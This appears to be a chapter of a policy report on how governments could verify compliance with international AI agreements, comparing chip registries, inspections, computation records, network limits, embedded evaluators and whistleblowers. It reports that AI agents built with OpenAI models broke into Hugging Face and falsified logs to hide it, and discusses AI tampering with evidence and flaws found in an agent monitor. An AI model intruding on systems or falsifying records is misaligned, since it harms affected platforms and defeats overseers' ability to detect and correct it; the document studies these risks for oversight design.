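Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips calculated. To learn that, a government needs records, equipment or people on the inside, so either the other side must consent or an insider must decide to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six ways to collect such evidence. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) also think verification is feasible for some important agreements after a period of research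 and preparation. Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to build the equipment and institutions now, before they decide whether to restrict AI.

### Chip registries and location checks

A registry lists every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and site, and owners must report each sale or move. MIRI's draft treaty would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s could perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would need a similar list to license chip buyers.

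Inspectors can check a registry by sampling. If a site lists 100,000 chips and 1% are missing, inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But sampling can't reveal chips that nobody listed, such as smuggled ones or a secret batch from a domestic factory.

Location checks make the registry harder to falsify between visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 200 km. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay. An owner who extracted the key could also answer from another machine.

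Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software of this kind, so the technology is fairly mature, but trust in it is still weak. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed mandatory tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. China would probably want to examine the design of any tracking feature, and the United States would want one in Huawei's chips too.

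### On-site inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) schedules inspections by how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of plutonium still in spent fuel within three months. An AI inspectorate could use the same principle, but some forbidden training runs would be over in weeks. One visit a quarter on a random day has a 16% chance of falling within a two-week run. Monthly visits raise the chance to 47%.

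Routine visits also cover only declared sites. For undeclared sites, MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects a particular place. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these since 1997, and inspectors can arrive in the country with as little as 12 hours' notice. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a request is a public accusation and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. Under similar rules, AI inspectors could arrive within days of a request, but governments might hesitate for much longer before making one.

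Inspectors can examine equipment, documents and wiring, and question staff. Inspectors are the most flexible source of evidence and the most intrusive. Much of what they would need to see could also help someone copy a model or plan sabotage.

### Records of what chips computed

Inspectors who arrive after a training run has ended need a record that its operators could not have altered. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to produce one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model's weights during the run. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer which run each fingerprint came from.

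Inspectors would test the transcript by re-running parts of it. They would start from one saved copy of the model, feed in the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer falsified 5% of a transcript's 10,000 segments, repeating 60 segments chosen at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one falsified segment. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating those 60 segments takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about nine days on 2,000 H100s. The checking computers could stay in the host country and report only whether each segment matched, so the model would never have to leave the country.

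The method has two main weaknesses. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the test must tolerate small mismatches without letting a cheater exploit that tolerance. Even a perfect transcript accounts only for the chips that produced it, so it would not reveal a second run on unlisted chips.

The AI system itself might tamper with the evidence. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hardware that the system under test cannot control should therefore write the records.

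Researchers have made more progress on checking finished models than on checking training runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a provider answered with the model it claims to use, by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. In its experiments, 300 tokens of output (roughly 200 words) were enough to detect a cruder 4-bit version of a model almost without error. A tool like this could help show that chips supposedly serving customers were doing so. But these results came from a laboratory, and there is no public record of a government testing DiFR or Shavit's scheme in a rival's data centre.

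### Limits on network connections

An agreement could limit how fast chips exchange data instead of recording what they do. This would make a large run physically difficult. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) describes a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can communicate at high speed only with a small group of others. Inspectors would check the seals and connections between groups.

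Suppose each group connects to the outside at one gigabit per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so exchanging one full update would take about four and a half hours. Sending text to a thousand users would use less than 1% of the connection's capacity. The limit would slow conventional training enormously but hardly affect ordinary chatbots.

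Better compression reduces the difference. If developers shrink each update a hundredfold, the exchange takes under three minutes. Reinforcement learning also lets separate copies of a model work on problems for long periods before sharing results. So network limits, like a compute cap, would need regular revision. Their advantage is fast detection, because a sensor on the connection could report excess traffic at once, and inspectors would see a broken seal at their next visit.

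### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

The first real trial of close access is taking place between private organisations. After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access" too. These evaluators could follow a model through training and talk to the staff who build it, which could shorten the hidden lag in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

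Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced the first partnership. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The closest access by an outside evaluator began in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity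 organisation reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company prefers this to full disclosure because it considers some safety information too sensitive to publish, such as "compute or training information". A rival would need that information to check compliance with a training cap. An evaluator could see the figures and publish only whether any run had exceeded the cap, but neither company has given its evaluators that task.

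OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with scoped access |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | One selected run in the first phase |
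| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the main objections to OpenAI's program. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" those promises. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask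 to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. The terms he quotes support that conclusion. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to disclose such limits as essential. That right would matter in a treaty too, because a refusal to confirm a finding is a sign that other parties can weigh.

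Outsiders can find problems within weeks, but publishing their findings takes longer. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, about 7 to 14 weeks after the report, depending on the review and when in August the report came out.

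METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to checking a training run, since it includes monitoring records and saved copies of the model. But OpenAI chose which run to show, and the work would not reveal one that OpenAI concealed. Anthropic and OpenAI also select their evaluators, and neither company's pledge covers a Chinese developer. Beijing would have little reason to accept an American non-profit's word about an American company, so a treaty would need evaluators chosen by both governments.

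### Whistleblowers and interviews

A secret training run needs engineers, electricians, managers and security staff, and any of them could report it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 in 200 chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% a year, or 22% a quarter. This is above the 17% that grim trigger needs when the contest has a 10% chance per quarter of ending for good.

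The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests a far lower rate of defection. If it employed 20,000 people for fourteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, it produced one important defector in 280,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 insiders would stay secret for 1,400 years on average. The rate for an AI project could be higher, because many Soviet employees probably didn't know the purpose of their work and AI researchers move between companies and countries more freely. Nobody knows where a secret AI project would fall between these extremes.

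Governments can make insiders more likely to come forward by offering legal protection, rewards, asylum and a secure way to make contact. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It doesn't protect anyone who reports to the Chinese government, and a Chinese engineer who told the US government about a secret run could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. A treaty would have to make reports to a joint body lawful in both countries. An employer can easily discourage contact if it learns who wants to talk, as OpenAI's approved list illustrates.

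Private interviews put less burden on individual employees because nobody has to volunteer if inspectors choose whom to interview at random. Inspectors can ask everyone the same questions, and conflicting answers may expose a false account. To protect technical secrets, the interviews could focus on one narrow question, such as whether anyone had worked on an undeclared run.

Witnesses can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the United States used his story in its case for war in 2003. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. He was largely right, but American officials still believed Iraq was hiding an arsenal. A whistleblower's report is therefore most useful when it gives inspectors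 something to check, such as a site's address or the serial numbers of its chips.

### Researchers' movements and publications

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that April, arguing that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, and the sign was easy to observe, but the publications had stopped about two years before he noticed.

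A lack of publications is weaker evidence of a secret government project in AI than in fields where researchers publish openly, because leading American laboratories already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. One stronger sign may be that many specialists in one technique leave their employers within a few months and stop attending conferences. Job changes, patents and recruitment notices could add detail, although companies also recruit entire teams from each other in ordinary competition.

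Travel restrictions are also ambiguous. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such advice could protect a secret programme, prevent the loss of commercial knowledge or reduce the risk of arrest abroad. Observing signs like these requires no new technology and little or no consent, but the signs are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a breach.

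### Incident reports

An accident can reveal a model that its developer had not announced. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, investigators may learn what it can do, who built it and how well the builder controls it. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create could carry this information, but the two governments have not settled what it should cover. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

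VOA reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI. Her colleague Kyle Chan expected both governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A forbidden training run that went smoothly would fit neither description, so incident reports are weak evidence about compliance with a compute cap, though they are stronger evidence about capability and control.

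Domestic laws already set deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Chinese cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 give many network operators four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. A government could pass on such reports quickly if the developer knew what had happened.

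The Hugging Face attack shows that a developer may not know when its own agents have caused an incident. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Public reports may also miss most incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 cases at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet.

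Governments are less likely to report their breaches honestly if doing so tends to provoke retaliation, so a government that promptly reports a breach should face much milder retaliation than one whose breach others discover.

### Proposals involving Chinese researchers

Chinese scientists have helped write some of the most specific proposals for verification. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The group's Beijing statement of March 2024 called for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Its Venice statement that September proposed agreements between national safety authorities on registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. It also called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and potentially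 by other states. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for red lines that governments could verify.

These statements commit only the people who signed them, but they suggest that well-placed Chinese experts could support a registry, incident reporting and joint research, even though Chinese officials treat American limits on capability as a trap.

Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed graded levels of AI risk. If the United States and China shared a scale, they could attach a duty to each level, such as routine notification for minor incidents and an immediate call between leaders for the worst. China's cybersecurity rules already sort incidents into four grades, so the approach would be familiar there. A scale based on harm would need additional criteria to classify breaches of a training cap, because a breach can be serious before it harms anyone.

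### How the signs compare

The lag and readiness entries below are judgements based on the assumption that both governments have accepted each method. "High" readiness means that existing tools would mostly be enough.

| Sign | What it observes | Likely lag | Main errors | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Who holds listed chips, and roughly where | Days to three months | Unlisted chips, stolen keys | Medium to high | Size and location of computing sites |
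| On-site inspection | Equipment, wiring and documents | Days after a request, months between routine visits | Short runs, undeclared sites | Medium | Potentially a great deal, including how to attack the site |
| Chip records and re-computation | What monitored chips calculated | Days to weeks after a run | Unmonitored chips, rounding differences | Low | Little, if the checking computers are secure |
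| Network limits | Whether groups of chips can exchange enough data for a large run | Immediate with sensors, months without | Training methods that need little communication | Low to medium | Design of the cluster |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, training and internal decisions | Weeks to notice, two to four months to publish | Narrow access, dependence on the host | Medium at home, low between rivals | Potentially most of a laboratory's secrets |
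| Whistleblowers and interviews | Intentions and hidden projects | Weeks to many years | Fear, mistakes and invention | Medium | Whatever the witness knows |
| Movements and publications | Changes in who works on what | Months to years | Ordinary commercial secrecy | High | Almost nothing new |
| Incident reports | Capabilities and loss of control | Hours to weeks after discovery | Unreported or unnoticed incidents | Medium | Weaknesses of models and networks |

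Chip records offer the best balance of speed and secrecy but need the most engineering. The methods that governments could use soonest mostly show where chips and people are, not what they are doing. A government that wanted an agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to combine several imperfect signs.

### Why two alarms are better than one

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating. A monitoring method sounds an alarm in 80% of cases with cheating and 10% of cases without. In 1,000 cases, the 50 with cheating produce 40 alarms, and the 950 without produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, therefore indicate cheating.

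If a second method has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, both alarms sound in 64% of cases with cheating and 1% of cases without. Two alarms together raise the probability of cheating to 77%, and a third independent alarm raises it to 96%. If only one of the two methods sounds an alarm, the probability is about 9%, and if neither does, it is below 0.3%.

Two alarms are weaker evidence of cheating when one event can trigger both. Suppose commercial data centre growth, which increases both power use and chip deliveries, causes half of each method's false alarms. Each method still gives a false alarm 10% of the time, but both now do so together in 5.3% of honest cases instead of 1%. The chance of cheating after two alarms is then 39%. If the methods always agreed, the second would add no information and the chance would remain 30%.

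The American case against Iraq had a related fault. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that several human sources had described the mobile laboratories. Curveball was the main source, and American intelligence had already labelled another a fabricator. The number of sources made the evidence look stronger than it was, because nobody had properly established how reliable or independent they were.

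A cheater can also make several detection methods fail together. A state that hid a cluster from the registry would probably also keep its chips from answering location checks, so both methods would miss it. Baker and colleagues call their six approaches largely independent because a defect in a chip's security features need not affect a whistleblower. Pairing a technical method with a human one should therefore improve detection more than pairing two methods that depend on the same chips or database.

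The next table applies the error rates above to grim trigger, with Axelrod's payoffs, δ = 0.9 and alarms that both governments see.

| Rule for retaliating | Breaches caught per round | False alarms per round | Detection needed to deter | Average payoff when both comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either alarm sounds | 96% | 19% | 49% | 1.74 |
| The only alarm sounds | 80% | 10% | 31% | 2.05 |
| Both alarms sound, with half of false alarms shared | 64% | 5.3% | 22% | 2.36 |
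| Both alarms sound, with independent errors | 64% | 1% | 13% | 2.83 |

Every rule deters cheating, but retaliating after either alarm wastes most of the benefit of cooperation. Requiring two alarms catches fewer breaches but leaves both sides much better off. If the alarms' errors are independent, an honest pair keeps more than 90% of the gain from cooperation (the difference between 1 point and 3).

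### Graded responses

After the first alarm in the example, a government is 30% sure that its rival cheated. Under grim trigger, it can only ignore the alarm or retaliate by abandoning the agreement. Suppose the government loses 10 points if it retaliates against an innocent rival and 20 if it ignores a real breach. Its expected loss is then about 7 points for retaliating and 6 for doing nothing. If it could instead give up one point to inspect first and act on the result, its total expected loss would fall to about 1.7 points, assuming the inspection misses a tenth of breaches and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms.

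Governments could agree in advance on how to respond to alarms. One alarm would lead to a private question and a request for records. If the answer was unsatisfactory or there was a second independent alarm, inspectors would visit. Confirmed breaches would bring a limited penalty, such as allowing the other side to carry out a run of the same size, and repeated or very large breaches would end the agreement. Refusing an inspection would also count as evidence of a breach, though states have refused inspections before to protect unrelated secrets.

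Even limited penalties must outweigh the gain from cheating. Matching one forbidden run with another resembles tit-for-tat, which requires much more reliable detection than grim trigger. Governments therefore need to keep the threat of ending the agreement, but they should carry it out only when the evidence is strong.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal privately with questions about the agreements limiting their missiles and missile defences. In 1973, the United States asked about new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold extra missiles. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres, and American intelligence later agreed. The Soviet Union also complained about shelters over American silos, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. Under a strict trigger, either suspicion might have ended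 the agreements.

Talks can also give a cheat time to finish. The table below shows the detection chance per quarter that grim trigger needs if retaliation has to wait for a consultation. It uses the earlier example of a contest with a 10% chance of ending each quarter and a discount factor of 0.95, and it ignores false alarms.

| Length of consultation | Suspected work continues | Suspected work pauses |
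|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 17% |
| One quarter | 24% | 20% |
| Two quarters | 37% | 23% |
| Three quarters | 68% | 27% |
| Four quarters | deterrence fails | 32% |

A consultation body could spend a few months on an inquiry, but a year would be too long unless the suspected work stopped in the meantime. The Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years from the radar's discovery to Moscow's admission. An AI agreement would need deadlines and a rule that work at the suspected site pauses during an inquiry. Outsiders could check a complete shutdown more easily than the purpose of a run, since the site's power use and cooling would fall sharply.

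Such a pause would also let each government harm the other with false accusations. A government might issue a challenge without any evidence if doing so would stop a rival's largest data centre for three months. The agreement could limit each side to a few challenges a year, require some evidence for each, and make the accuser pay for the lost time when inspectors found nothing.
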